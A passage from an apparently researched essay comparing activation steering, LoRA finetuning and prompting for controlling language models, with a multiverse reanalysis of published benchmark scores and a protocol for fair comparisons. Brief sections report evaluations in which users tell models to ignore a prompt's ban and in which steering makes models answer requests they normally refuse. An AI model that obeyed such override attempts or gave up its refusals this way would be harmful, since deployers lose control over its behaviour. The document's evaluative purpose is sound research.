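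Copying a published score saves money and avoids the suspicion that a researcher has rerun a rival method carelessly, but it also means that every paper shares the same error. AxBench's prompting score of 0.731, based on 2,500 answers, has a standard error of roughly 0.016. If that score were 0.016 too low by chance, every paper that copied it would give its own method the same undeserved advantage, so three papers that each beat 0.731 are not three independent confirmations.

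Copying a competing method's score also means keeping the settings behind it, such as AxBench's limit of 128 tokens. When Wu, Yu and colleagues tried longer limits with prompted models, scores generally rose, and on average they were highest at 768 tokens. They used that limit for Gemma 3, which favored prompting, but kept 128 for Gemma 2 to stay consistent with AxBench. They also suspect that the judge gives longer answers higher scores, which may explain some of the rise.

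The larger problem is probably unequal effort. Wu, Yu and colleagues did 72 tuning runs on the Gemma 2 models for each combination of trained method and objective, and 168 on the Gemma 3 models. They used the Gemma 2 prompts from AxBench unchanged.

### What the finetuned models learned from

AxBench's finetuned models learned to predict example answers. For each concept they had 72 answers that contained it, and training minimised

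−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the instruction and yₜ is the answer's token at position t. This objective raises the probability of the example answer, but it never compares that answer with the one the model would otherwise have given.

Wu, Arora and colleagues deliberately used little training data because they wanted a cheap alternative to sparse autoencoders. They put the cost of all 144 examples for a concept at about $0.008, so ten times as many would have cost about eight cents to write, though training would also have cost more. They varied the amount of data for ReFT-r1 from 6 examples to 144 and found that the gains levelled off. But LoRA may need more examples before it stops improving, because it trains more parameters than ReFT-r1, which learns only a single vector.

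The training instructions also differed from the test instructions, a mismatch that could not hurt prompting. AxBench sorts concepts into text, code and mathematics and draws training instructions from the matching category, but all its test instructions are general requests. A third of the concepts for layer 20 of the 9B model are about code or mathematics, so a model might learn to insert a concept into programming exercises and then be tested on a question about herbs. Wu, Yu and colleagues found that scores differed a good deal between the three categories and suspected that this mismatch was the cause. They removed it from their training data for Gemma 3, but not for Gemma 2.

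### RePS

RePS replaces prediction with preference. Each of its 72 training examples contains an instruction x, an ordinary answer y and an answer yᶜ that includes the concept. With steering switched on, training tries to increase

Δ⁺ = β · (1/|yᶜ|) log p(yᶜ | x) − (1/|y|) log p(y | x)

where |y| is the answer's length in tokens. Dividing by length stops long answers from looking improbable merely because they are long. The weight β is the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities in the unsteered model, or 1 if that is larger, so training pushes harder when the model finds the steered answer unnatural.

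A second term, Δ⁻, swaps the two answers. For a single vector, it applies when the vector's direction has been removed from the activations. For LoRA, it applies at negative strengths. The loss for each example is

−log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Suppose β is 3 and the average log-probability per token is −1.5 for the steered answer and −1.0 for the ordinary one. Then Δ⁺ = 3(−1.5) + 1.0 = −3.5, and the first part of the loss is 3.53. If training moves the averages to −0.5 and −2.0, Δ⁺ becomes 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.47. Under the prediction objective, only the improvement in the steered answer would have lowered the loss.

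BiPO, an earlier preference method, measures both answers against the original model, which discourages large departures from it. Wu, Yu and colleagues argue that this is a mistake when the goal is answers the original model would almost never give. A BiPO-trained vector scored 0.173 on the 2B model's layer-20 concepts, against 0.606 for RePS, so preference data alone does not explain RePS's success.

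The next table separates the effect of the objective from that of other changes, using the layer-20 concepts for both models. For LoRA, "layer 20" refers only to the list of concepts, since LoRA changes four layers.

| Training | LoRA, 2B | LoRA, 9B | Single vector, 2B | Single vector, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, in AxBench | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.001 | 0.024 |
| Prediction, retuned | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.568 | 0.788 |
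| RePS | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 | 0.731 | 1.075 |

On the 2B model, RePS raises LoRA's score from 0.641 to 0.793, above prompting's. But slightly more than half of that rise, 0.082 out of 0.152, came before the objective changed. Wu, Yu and colleagues had already retuned the training and varied the strength of the correction during it. They had also selected LoRA's strength from 14 options at test time, as is done for steering vectors. AxBench had not done this for LoRA.

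The single vectors show the effect of implementation even more clearly. AxBench's directly trained vector scored almost nothing, but with essentially the same objective and better training, it reached 0.788 on the 9B model. RePS added only another 0.104. In this case, training quality mattered far more than the choice of objective, and a reader who saw only AxBench's result could easily have concluded that the idea did not work.

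On the 9B model, LoRA scores about 0.6 whatever the objective, far below prompting's 1.075. The settings used, rather than finetuning in general, may explain the low scores. Wu, Yu and colleagues tried learning rates of 0.04 and 0.08 for this model, while AxBench had tried 0.0003 to 0.005. They later listed lower rates for LoRA on Gemma 3 to get good performance. They chose settings using three concepts, picked because a RePS-trained vector's scores on them tracked the average, which may have suited vectors better than LoRA. They acknowledge that a longer search might improve LoRA and LoReFT.

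### Steering against finetuning with ten examples

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, gave finetuning even less data. Their method takes a steering vector v from a classifier trained to detect a concept, then learns how strongly to apply it at each token:

h' = h + (c · h + b) v

The method learns c and b at every layer by training to predict example answers, and it keeps v fixed. If h = (2, −1, 0.5), c = (1, 0, −2) and b = 1, the strength h · c + b is 1 + 1 = 2. If the next token has h = (−1, 0, 1), the strength is −3 + 1 = −2, so the method pushes in the opposite direction. PSR also varies its strength, but it learns v as well and never reverses the push.

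The tasks included solving mathematics problems step by step, writing C++ and translating quotations. Each task had ten example answers and 50 test questions. The table shows accuracy averaged over ten tasks.

| Method | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual steering | 58.3 | 86.3 | 83.5 | 88.4 |
| Fixed-strength steering | 52.5 | 64.0 | 74.6 | 75.1 |
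| LoRA | 62.4 | 78.8 | 82.9 | 77.9 |
| ReFT | 65.1 | 76.8 | 73.7 | 84.9 |

Contextual steering outperforms LoRA finetuning on three models, though its lead on Llama-3.1-8B is well within chance, and finetuning does better on the smallest model. The data budgets were not quite equal, because steering also used 50 to 200 labelled prompts per task to find its direction. Hsu and colleagues reasonably point out that a label costs much less than a written answer, but a developer with 200 labelled prompts might well afford more than ten written answers.

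They claim an advantage over finetuning only where labelled data is limited. LoRA has to learn what to change and by how much from the same ten answers, while contextual steering gets its direction separately. More answers should therefore help LoRA more than contextual steering, but the results with 72 examples do not settle this. Under RePS, LoRA beats a single vector on the 2B model and loses to it on the 9B.

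Contextual steering is also partly finetuning. On Qwen, learned strengths along a random direction averaged 72.4 over all eleven tasks, compared with 65.1 for a fixed strength along the proper direction. Learned strengths along the proper direction averaged 86.5. Training on example answers evidently accounts for a good part of the improvement.

The main comparison leaves out prompting, which appears only in an appendix. On Qwen, prompting averages 86.8 over the ten tasks, about the same as contextual steering's 86.3. At least one of the prompts looks weak. On a task where the model should refuse toxic requests, the prompt lowered Qwen's score from 83 to 68, while contextual steering raised it to 97. Without that task, prompting leads by 88.9 to 85.1. On an eleventh task, answering requests the model would normally refuse, prompting scores 13 and contextual steering 88. Over all eleven tasks,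 steering leads by 86.5 to 80.1.

### Larger models

In AxBench, moving from the 2B to the 9B model raised prompting's score but slightly lowered LoRA's. The contrast is sharper with RePS, where LoRA led prompting by 0.062 on the smaller model but trailed it by 0.444 on the larger one, an interaction of −0.506. A researcher who tested only the smaller model would therefore have reported LoRA as the winner instead of prompting.

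Single vectors do gain from larger models. The vectors below use RePS.

| Model | Prompting | Single vector | Gap | Vector as share of prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.731 | 0.606 | 0.125 | 83% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.075 | 0.892 | 0.183 | 83% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.486 | 1.230 | 0.256 | 83% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.547 | 1.269 | 0.278 | 82% |

Prompting's lead over steering grows with model size when measured as a difference in scores, but the ratio between the scores stays almost constant. Neither trend deserves much weight, because the Gemma 3 tests used longer answers, fewer concepts and better training data, and because the results depend so much on the layer. The 2B model's vector beats prompting by 0.756 to 0.698 on the layer-10 concepts, while the 9B model's vector reaches only 58 per cent of prompting's score on the layer-31 concepts.

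Hsu and colleagues report a higher average score for contextual steering than for prompting on both the 1B and the 70B Llama, so their results do not show a simple effect of model size either. On the 70B, steering scores higher mostly because the prompt again did badly at refusing toxic requests.

### Is prompting a fair rival?

Prompting arguably has an unfair advantage, because developers train instruction-tuned models at length to follow written requests but not to respond sensibly to a vector added at layer 20. A comparison of the two methods therefore partly measures how much training each has received. Wu, Yu and colleagues make a version of this argument, suggesting that steering has lagged because its training objectives ignore the human preferences that shaped the models.

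Zhengxuan Wu, who worked on both AxBench and RePS, draws the opposite conclusion in *On representation steering*. He argues that because of that training, prompting is the standard way to control a model, so steering researchers should always compare against it first. He also rejects the common defence that steering uses fewer resources. He estimates that even a 400-token prompt adds only 0.24 per cent to the computation at a context of 4,096 tokens, while a steering vector needs extra files and engineering.

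Wu's view seems right for a developer, who has no reason to ignore the benefits of training that has already happened. An interpretability researcher who wants to know whether a vector represents a concept learns much less from seeing a prompt outperform steering. The vector can represent the concept accurately and still control the model less well than a prompt, which the model was trained to follow.

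The training can also hurt prompting, however, because it teaches models to refuse. This is why prompts scored between 4 and 13 per cent on Hsu and colleagues' anti-refusal task, while contextual steering scored between 65 and 88. A model that follows instructions well may also obey a user who tells it to ignore the prompt. In the attack test, the score for a ban placed before the request fell from 0.561 on the 9B model to 0.275 on the 27B. Wu, Yu and colleagues attribute this to the larger models' greater willingness to follow instructions, including instructions to ignore the ban. Steering also weakened, but it still scored well above prompting. Even if prompting is the right method to compare with steering, analysts still have to decide whether the test should include users who try to override the prompt.

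### Today's frontier models

Most of this evidence comes from models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and the largest model discussed here has 70 billion. The strongest current models are mostly closed. Outsiders can prompt them but cannot access their activations, so only their owners can run the full comparison. Wu, Yu and colleagues cite one such attempt, a 2025 post by Alex Turner and colleagues at Google on steering Gemini, as evidence that BiPO works less well on production-sized models. But BiPO also did badly on the small Gemma models, so we can infer little from this about how better steering methods would do on large ones.

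Prompting's advantage at adding a topic to an answer probably carries over to frontier models, since they follow instructions better than Gemma 2 does, but the specific scores almost certainly do not. A benchmark like AxBench would then be less useful, because its scale stops at 2. Prompting already scores 1.547 on the 27B model, and if it reached 1.9 on a frontier model, even perfect steering could lead by only 0.1. Tests with hostile users or very long conversations would leave more room for either method to win. Researchers can run these tests now on large open-weight models, and the results would be a better guide to frontier systems than another comparison on Gemma-2-2B.

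## What does a multiverse analysis of a published comparison show?

The strength of the rival prompt can also change whether steering or prompting wins, as can the choice of concepts, steering strength, metric and judge. Most studies vary these choices one at a time, if at all, and so miss effects that appear only in combination. A multiverse analysis, a method from psychology, runs every reasonable combination of choices and reports all the results. It needs only a list of choices and a result for each combination, so anyone can run a small one on a published table.

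### Running every combination

Steegen et al. (2016) introduced multiverse analysis by reanalysing two studies of whether the menstrual cycle affects women's religious and political views. The original researchers had reported that, at the fertile stage of the cycle, single women were less religious and women in committed relationships were more religious.

Steegen et al. began by listing five choices that the original researchers had made in preparing their data: which days count as fertile, how to estimate the start of the next period, who counts as single, whether to exclude women with unusual cycle lengths, and whether to exclude women who were unsure of their dates.

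The analyst next decides which options are reasonable. Steegen et al. took many of theirs from other papers by the same research group, which had sorted women into high-fertility and low-fertility groups in five different ways. One answer to the question about relationships, "dating or involved with only one partner", was also ambiguous. An analyst could count these women as single, count them as being in a relationship, or leave them out.

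The analyst then runs every combination of choices. The first study had 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations. Steegen et al. dropped 60 inconsistent ones, leaving 120. For example, they dropped combinations that used one measure of cycle length to exclude women and another to date their next period.

Finally, the analyst plots the results in a histogram to show how much they vary. The original result for religiosity in the first study was statistically significant (p = 0.012), but only 7 of the 120 combinations gave a significant result. In the larger second study, for four of the five outcomes, between 42 and 57 per cent of combinations gave a significant result.

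A grid with one cell for each combination can show which choices change the result. For social attitudes in the second study, the result was significant in nearly all combinations that counted the ambiguous group as single, and in none that counted it as being in a relationship. Steegen et al. concluded that researchers should write a clearer question, which would have cut the number of combinations from 120 to 40. They call this "deflating" the multiverse.

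### Testing all the results together

A related method, specification curve analysis, adds a significance test for the whole set of results. In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) sort the estimates from lowest to highest and mark the choices that produced each one below it. They include a specification only if it fits the theory, is statistically valid and does not duplicate another. For instance, adding 1 to a variable before taking its logarithm is almost the same as adding 1.1, so including both would make their shared result look more common than it is.

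In one example, Simonsohn and colleagues examined a disputed claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because people take them less seriously. They identified 1,728 reasonable specifications for testing it. The estimates ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 more for a feminine name. Most were positive, but only 37 were statistically significant.

That is less support than it may seem. If names had no effect and each test had a 5 per cent false-positive rate, an average of 86 specifications would be significant by chance, about 43 of them in the predicted direction. The number in any one dataset could be far from that average, because all the specifications use the same hurricanes. A chance pattern that makes one significant will probably make many others significant too, so an analyst can't treat them as 1,728 separate tests.

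Simonsohn and colleagues deal with this by shuffling the names among the hurricanes, which breaks any real link between names and deaths, and running all 1,728 specifications on the shuffled data. They repeat this many times to see what results to expect when names have no effect. If, say, 30 of 1,000 shuffles produced at least as many significant results as the real data, the p-value for the whole curve would be about 0.03.

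A steering researcher could use the same test. If a vector and a prompt work equally well, it shouldn't matter which scores are labeled "vector" and which "prompt". For each concept, the researcher would randomly decide whether to swap the labels on all of its scores, then recompute every comparison. This requires scores for individual concepts, which papers often leave out of their tables.

### The learning rate and the winning optimiser

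Analysts cannot run every combination when a choice is continuous, as steering strength is. In *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022) run a sample of combinations and fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result for the remaining combinations and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. They then choose new combinations to reduce the overall uncertainty, whereas ordinary tuning would look for the highest score and reveal little about the rest of the range.

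They applied this to a dispute about optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. An earlier paper had reported that a simple optimiser, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, did better than the popular Adam. Two replications found that this advantage disappeared when they tuned ε, a tiny constant in Adam's formula that most people leave at its default value.

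Bell and colleagues compared SGD and Adam on an image-classification task, sampling 96 combinations of ε and the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. SGD did better across a wide middle range of learning rates. Adam did better at low rates and apparently at very high ones, where the predictions were less certain. The learning rate explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the gap between the optimisers, and ε explained almost none. A researcher who tested only one learning rate could therefore have found either optimiser better, depending on the rate. With a well-chosen rate, the optimisers differed little in accuracy.

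A second analysis tested whether models trained on large batches of examples do worse on new data. Batch size alone explained about 2 per cent of the variation in accuracy, and the learning rate alone about 3 per cent. When their interactions with other choices were included, the figures were about 15 and 19 per cent, with wide margins of error. Accuracy stayed high as long as the learning rate rose with the batch size. An analyst who varied only batch size could easily have blamed large batches for a drop in accuracy caused by leaving the learning rate unchanged.

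The choice of dataset explained far more, 83 per cent, but probably only because no model learned anything useful on one of the three datasets. A single option on which everything fails can therefore account for most of the variation in a multiverse analysis. The same risk arises when a set of concepts includes some that steering can hardly produce.

Bell and colleagues put the computing cost of the whole project at about $775. Others have since applied multiverse analysis to models' internal representations. For example, *Mapping the Multiverse of Latent Representations* (Wayland, Coupette and Rieck, 2024) measures how much those representations change with choices about training and data.

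### Ranking the choices

In October 2026, Rewolinski and colleagues proposed a way to rank choices by importance, called DECIDE. It compares specifications that differ in only one choice. In its standard form, it calculates two quantities for each choice:

total effect = average, over all settings of the other choices, of the variance between this choice's options

main effect = variance between this choice's options, after averaging over all settings of the other choices

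Suppose steering beats a short prompt by 0.1 with judge A and loses to it by 0.1 with judge B, and the results are reversed for a long prompt. Averaged over the two prompts, steering's lead is 0 with either judge, so the judge's main effect is 0. But changing the judge always changes the winner. For each prompt, the two leads are 0.1 and −0.1, which have a variance of 0.01, so the judge's total effect is 0.01. An analyst who looked only at the averages would wrongly conclude that the judge didn't matter.

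One of the seven choices in analyzing the hurricane data is whether to take the logarithm of the damage a storm caused. Its main effect is the smallest of the seven, at 0.001, but its total effect is the third largest, at 1.035. The choice matters a good deal, but the direction of its effect depends on the other choices.

Analysts often rank choices by fitting a regression that predicts the result from the choices. Rewolinski and colleagues argue that this is unnecessary when every result is already known, and that it can mislead. On the hurricane data, a regression without interactions explained only about half the variation (adjusted R² of 0.49) and ranked the logarithm last.

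Their objection does not rule out the approach of Bell and colleagues, who needed a model because they could not run every learning rate. DECIDE can handle some gaps but otherwise requires a result for every combination, which may be impractical when each result needs thousands of new answers from a language model.

### 324 comparisons from one table

The main results in SteerEval, a benchmark by Xu and colleagues that tests concepts at three levels of detail, are well suited to a small multiverse analysis. The analysis below is a new calculation from their published scores.

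The published results cover three models, three domains and three levels of detail. They include two scores for each method, one for the concept alone and one for the composite. The prompts contain either no examples or three, and the steering vectors are built with principal component analysis (PCA), difference in means or RePS. Comparing every steering score with the corresponding score for each prompt gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 324 comparisons.

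In each one, steering wins if it scores higher than prompting. On Gemma's general personality traits, for example, difference in means gets a concept score of 3.16 and the zero-shot prompt gets 2.57, so steering wins. On the composite score, difference in means and the three-shot prompt both get 3.10. This is one of two ties, and neither counts as a win for steering.

Steering wins 52 of the 324 comparisons, or 16 per cent.

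| Choice | Steering's wins with each option | Comparisons per option |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | General trait 38, way of expressing it 14, exact string 0 | 108 |
| Steering method | RePS 31, difference in means 21, PCA 0 | 108 |
| Domain | Personality 28, language features 20, sentiment 4 | 108 |
| Model | Gemma 23, Qwen 17, Llama 12 | 108 |
| Prompt | Zero-shot 36, three-shot 16 | 162 |
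| Metric | Concept score 32, composite score 20 | 162 |

All of steering's wins come from RePS and difference in means on the first two levels of detail, and only four involve sentiment. Steering wins 16 per cent of the comparisons overall, but more than a third of those on general traits and none of those on exact strings.

DECIDE can also rank the six choices by their total effect. If a win for steering counts as 1 and anything else as 0, the 324 results have a variance of 0.135. The two prompts form 162 pairs of otherwise identical comparisons, and in 20 of these pairs steering beats one prompt but not the other. Each of those 20 pairs has a variance of 0.25 and the rest have zero, so the total effect of the prompt, which is the average variance across pairs, is 0.25 × 20/162 = 0.031, or 23 per cent of the overall variance. The same calculation works for the other choices, except that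 those with three options form 108 groups of three.

| Choice | Groups in which the result changes | Main effect (% of variance) | Total effect (% of variance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | 40 of 108 | 16 | 61 |
| Steering method | 33 of 108 | 11 | 50 |
| Domain | 29 of 108 | 6 | 44 |
| Model | 16 of 108 | 1 | 24 |
| Prompt | 20 of 162 | 3 | 23 |
| Metric | 12 of 162 | 1 | 14 |

The six main effects add up to only 38 per cent of the variance, and interactions between choices account for the other 62 per cent. Studying one choice at a time would therefore miss most of what determines the winner in this table. The total effects add up to more than 100 per cent because each interaction counts towards every choice involved in it.

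The choice of prompt has a main effect of only 3 per cent because steering loses to the zero-shot prompt in 126 of 162 comparisons, and adding examples to the prompt changes none of those results. The prompt matters mainly where steering is competitive. Steering beats the zero-shot prompt in the other 36 comparisons, but adding three examples turns 18 of those wins into losses and 2 into ties.

The metric also matters most in close comparisons. Steering wins 32 comparisons on the concept score. Switching to the composite score removes 12 of those wins and adds none.

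Together, these two choices can turn a strong result for steering into a weak one. The next table shows how many of the nine model-domain combinations RePS wins on general traits.

| | Zero-shot prompt | Three-shot prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Concept score | 8 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Composite score | 6 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

One researcher could report that RePS beats prompting in eight of nine tests of general traits, and another, using the same models, concepts, judge and steered answers, could report that it wins only two. Both could defend their choices. The first result uses the concept score, which suits a study of whether a vector represents a trait, and a zero-shot prompt, which is the usual baseline. But the second seems more useful to a developer, who also needs relevant and fluent answers and could easily add three examples to a prompt, since anyone with enough data to train a RePS vector already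 has them.

### How far to trust the count

The 324 comparisons are far from independent. They come from only 135 sets of answers, one for each method on each model, domain and level. Every set of steered answers appears in four comparisons and every set of prompted answers in six, so one unlucky run can change several results. The two metrics also overlap, because the composite score includes the concept score.

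For this reason, 52 out of 324 does not mean that steering has a 16 per cent chance of being better. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman discuss the mistake of assuming that the most common result is the most likely to be right, which other researchers have called an "illusion of probability". The frequency of a result also depends on which options the analyst included. With the same scores, but without PCA and the exact strings, steering would win 52 of 144 comparisons, or 36 per cent. On general traits alone, still without PCA, it would win 38 of 72, or 53 per cent.

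Counting wins also ignores margins. Steering wins by a median of 0.32 points on the 0-to-4 scale and loses by a median of about 1.4. Prompting is therefore further ahead than it appears from the count, mostly because steering does badly on exact strings and PCA is weak everywhere.

The overall pattern is much more reliable than most of the individual wins. Small random errors would not change steering's total of 52 wins much, because only 9 wins and 9 losses are by 0.10 or less. If every close win became a loss, steering would have 43 wins. If every close loss and both ties became wins, it would have 63. But the errors may be larger than 0.10, since each score covers only eight concepts. If the gap between two methods varied across concepts with a standard deviation of 0.6, the average gap would have a standard error of about 0.21, and only 19 of the 52 wins would exceed twice that.

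The analysis also cannot measure the effect of choices that Xu and colleagues kept fixed. They used GPT-4.1-mini to judge every answer and chose every steering strength by the same rule, using five validation questions. A different judge or rule could matter more than anything in the table. The rule may explain part of steering's failure on exact strings, because the search chose the lowest strength for most of them on Gemma. If so, some of the 61 per cent for level of detail might come from what DECIDE would call an interaction with a choice that the table does not vary. Xu and colleagues say they do not claim to have tuned every concept optimally, especially at the two finer levels.

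### Do multiverses mix good and bad specifications?

A common objection is that a multiverse treats good and bad analyses alike. Del Giudice and Gangestad raise a version of it when they distinguish equivalent, inferior and uncertain options. Rohrer and colleagues summarise an example that the sociologist Katrin Auspurg used to make the objection in 2025. She reanalysed a very large multiverse whose creators had concluded that results varied widely. Once she had settled on one precise question, many of the models were no longer justified, and those models had produced much of the variation.

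SteerEval's table is open to the same criticism. Including PCA may be unfair to steering, since few people who wanted to steer a model would choose it over RePS. The level of detail and the domain are also not really analytic choices in the way the metric is. Whether steering can convey enthusiasm is a different question from whether it can produce the word "hooray", and there is no reason to expect the same answer.

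The usual reply is that a multiverse should include only reasonable options. Steegen et al. accept that judging what is reasonable is subjective, but argue that reporting only one combination is more misleading. They also point out that readers can apply their own judgement to the full grid. For example, someone who rejects PCA can ignore that third of the SteerEval comparisons and use the rest, which would be impossible if Xu et al. had published only one average for steering. Bell et al. add that an analyst who lists the options has to state which choices might matter, so critics can add others.

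This reply works well for the SteerEval table, where the disputed options are easy to identify and remove. It works less well when experts disagree about most of the options. Rohrer and colleagues describe two research groups that each ran a specification curve analysis on the same three datasets about teenagers' use of digital technology. The first group concluded that any link with well-being was small. The second, which looked specifically at girls and social media, found a substantial negative link. The groups disagreed about which specifications belonged in the analysis.

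A multiverse analysis can still help show what researchers disagree about. Simonsohn and colleagues distinguish researchers who disagree about which specifications are valid from those who accept the same set but report different parts of it. If two steering researchers agree that both metrics and both prompts are reasonable, but one reports eight wins out of nine and the other reports two, the problem is selective reporting, and reporting all the results resolves it. If they disagree about whether exact strings are a fair test of steering, running more specifications won't help, and they need to argue about what people use steering for.

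### Would a few well-chosen comparisons do better?

Auspurg proposes assessing robustness with a few carefully considered models instead of an enormous number of regressions. One way to do this with SteerEval is to compare the best steering method with the best prompt for each model, domain, level and metric. This reduces the 324 comparisons to 54, of which steering wins 11 and ties 2.

| | Concept score | Composite score |
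|---|---|---|
| General traits | 6 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Ways of expressing them | 2 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Exact strings | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

For a developer, this smaller table is probably better than the full count because it doesn't penalise steering for a method that nobody would choose, or prompting for leaving out examples. It shows that, on these models, the best steering method often expresses general traits more strongly than the best prompt but rarely gives better answers overall. Picking the best method after seeing the scores inflates both sides' results a little. Steering could gain more from this because it had three candidates and prompting had two, but one of the three, PCA, was never close to being the best.

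But the smaller table doesn't show that adding examples to the prompt reversed or erased more than half of steering's wins against the zero-shot prompt. A reader trying to reconcile two papers that used different prompts would need the larger analysis. The smaller table also depends on who chooses the comparisons. Short et al. (2026) point out in a guide to multiverse analysis that researchers' choices are often defensible but seldom have a strong theoretical basis, so a researcher who invented a steering method may sincerely consider the comparisons that favour it the most sensible.

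Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, recommend a compromise that other researchers call a "mini-multiverse". The researcher varies only the few choices that seem most important, and preregisters them because the selection itself could favour one result. In one of their examples, they varied six choices in a study of how much news outlets report on China, which gave 144 combinations. The estimated effect of a country's trade with China was positive in all of them, but some estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect.

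Linde and colleagues also want researchers to report combinations that fail to produce a usable result, which papers usually leave out. In steering research, these would include steering strengths at which answers never end or lose all meaning. Leaving them out usually makes steering look better than it is.

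## How should a comparison be run and reported?

Analysts can best avoid arbitrary choices by starting from a decision that somebody has to make. For example, a company might run an open-weight model as a customer-support assistant, set its tone with prompts, and want to know whether steering vectors or LoRA finetuning would work better.

### Start with the decision

Before building anything, the company should write down which methods it will compare, which concepts it needs, how customers will use the assistant, how much loss of quality it will accept, and how large a lead would make it switch methods. It might compare prompting, single steering vectors and LoRA on single-turn requests in English, and require a quality score of at least 85 out of 100. Steering needs extra files and engineering, so the company might switch to it only if it leads by at least 5 points on a 100-point scale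 of concept expression.

The concepts should be drawn at random from a list of what users want. If the company has records of 300 tones its clients have requested and draws 40 at random, the results apply to all 300. If an engineer picks 40 tones that seem suitable, nobody can say which larger set they represent.

### Decide what to fix and what to vary

The next step is to sort the remaining choices, along the lines that Del Giudice and Gangestad suggest.

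| Kind of choice | Examples | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Defines the question | Model, list of concepts, whether users are hostile | Fix it, and limit the conclusion to it |
| Has a clearly better option | Tuning and testing on separate instructions | Use the better option |
| Arbitrary | Which capable judge, how to word its question | Vary it and report every result |
| Open to reasonable disagreement | How to combine relevance and fluency | Report each option separately |

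It is sometimes hard to decide whether the options for a choice are equivalent or one is better. Linde and colleagues reanalysed a study that had used one language model to classify politicians' statements because that model scored best on a test set. They treated the other classifiers as equivalent to it rather than inferior, because a test score does not show whether a classifier's mistakes will bias the later analysis. The same reasoning applies to judges in steering research, since the judge that agrees best with people on average may still be biased towards one method.

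Linde and colleagues also recommend varying some choices about which data to include, some about how to measure the outcome and some about which statistical method to use. They found that people often leave such choices to software defaults without noticing. In a steering comparison, the sampling temperature, repetition penalty and token limit are easy to overlook.

### Give every method the same chance to improve

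For each concept, the company needs three separate sets of data: examples for building the vectors, prompts and finetuned models; 10 instructions for tuning; and 20 instructions for the final test. Each method may use all the building examples and gets 12 attempts. For steering, these could be four strengths at each of three layers. For prompting, they could be four wordings, each with zero, three or six worked examples. For LoRA, they could be four learning rates at each of three strengths.

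Tuning both methods equally can reverse a result. *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers* (2026) compares two network designs. When both used the same training settings, the flat design had the lower prediction error, by 0.199. When each used its own best of eight settings, the hierarchical design had the lower error, by 0.235. The search used a single random seed, so chance may account for some of the change.

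It is less clear how many attempts are enough. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) tuned algorithms that learn by trial and error, with up to 200 attempts for each algorithm and dataset. On one group of tasks, the ranking of the algorithms came close to its final order within 10 to 25 attempts. On another, the ranking still changed with the number of attempts even after the scores had begun to level off. In *Regime-Conditioned Evaluation in Multi-Context Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which compares methods for choosing the next experiment to run, one of three methods ranked first with a budget of 20 trials and last with 100. The company should therefore report the winner after 4, 8 and 12 attempts. This takes little extra work, because the company already has the tuning scores and needs new test answers only where a smaller budget selects a different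 setting.

Giving each method the same number of attempts is not perfectly fair, because training a LoRA takes longer than changing a steering strength, and a skilled prompt writer will get more from 12 attempts than a novice. Reporting the computing time and working hours for each method lets readers judge how fair the comparison is.

The company should also keep the results of failed attempts. When Bell and colleagues tuned two settings of a simple classifier, a search for the highest score suggested that only one small region worked well. A search designed to explore, with the same number of runs, found a long plateau of good settings. A developer would prefer a steering strength in the middle of such a plateau to one on a narrow peak, even if their best scores were equal.

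### Compare at the same quality

After tuning, the company tests each method at five levels of control, from weak to strong. It varies the strength of steering and LoRA, and the wording of the prompt, for example from "use a warm tone where it fits" to "make the warmth obvious in every sentence". It then plots concept expression against quality for each method and compares the curves at the same quality, as Heyman and Vandeputte did with coherence. If a method has no answers near a given quality, the company should leave that entry blank.

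Methods should be compared at more than one quality level, because the winner can change between levels. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* repeats a comparison with minimum quality ratings of 75, 80, 85 and 90. The paper's own method leads at the first three, but at 90 its gain over the unsteered model falls to 17 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for a rival steering method. In the paper's plots for personality and emotion, quality is the lower of the fluency and relevance ratings. This is a sensible rule for the company too, because a fluent answer doesn't help a customer if it is irrelevant.

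A chart of trait scores can leave out a loss in answer quality. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering matched or beat prompting at producing personality traits and misaligned behaviour, and the paper calls it highly effective for such dispositions. But across all the behaviours tested, steered answers averaged 44 out of 100 for relevance and 49 for coherence, while prompted answers averaged about 80 and 88. These averages include behaviours that steering handled badly, such as imitating public figures, so the loss on personality alone may be smaller. Without curves of trait score against answer quality, a reader cannot tell whether steering would still match prompting at equal quality.

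### Score the stored answers more than once

The company should save every answer, including those from tuning, and have at least two judges from different model families score them all. Ideally, no model from these families wrote the prompts. With the tuning answers saved, the company can also use each judge's scores to choose settings, then have the same judge evaluate those settings.

People should rate a sample that includes prompted answers, because agreement on steered answers alone cannot reveal a bias toward one method. Two answers for each concept and method would make 240 answers, or 80 per method. Two people should rate each answer without knowing which method produced it.

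A comparison should report the average gap between judge and human scores for steered answers, minus the same gap for prompted answers. If the judge scores steered answers 6 points higher than people do and prompted answers 2 points higher, it favours steering by 4 points. With 80 answers per method, if the gap for single answers has a standard deviation of 20, the standard error of this difference is 20 × √(2/80), or about 3.2 points. A sample of this size would reveal a bias of 10 points but could easily miss one of 4.

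### Resample concepts, not answers

The 20 test answers about warmth are not 20 independent pieces of evidence about tones in general. If the warmth vector is poor, all 20 will suffer. The design effect measures how much this inflates the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

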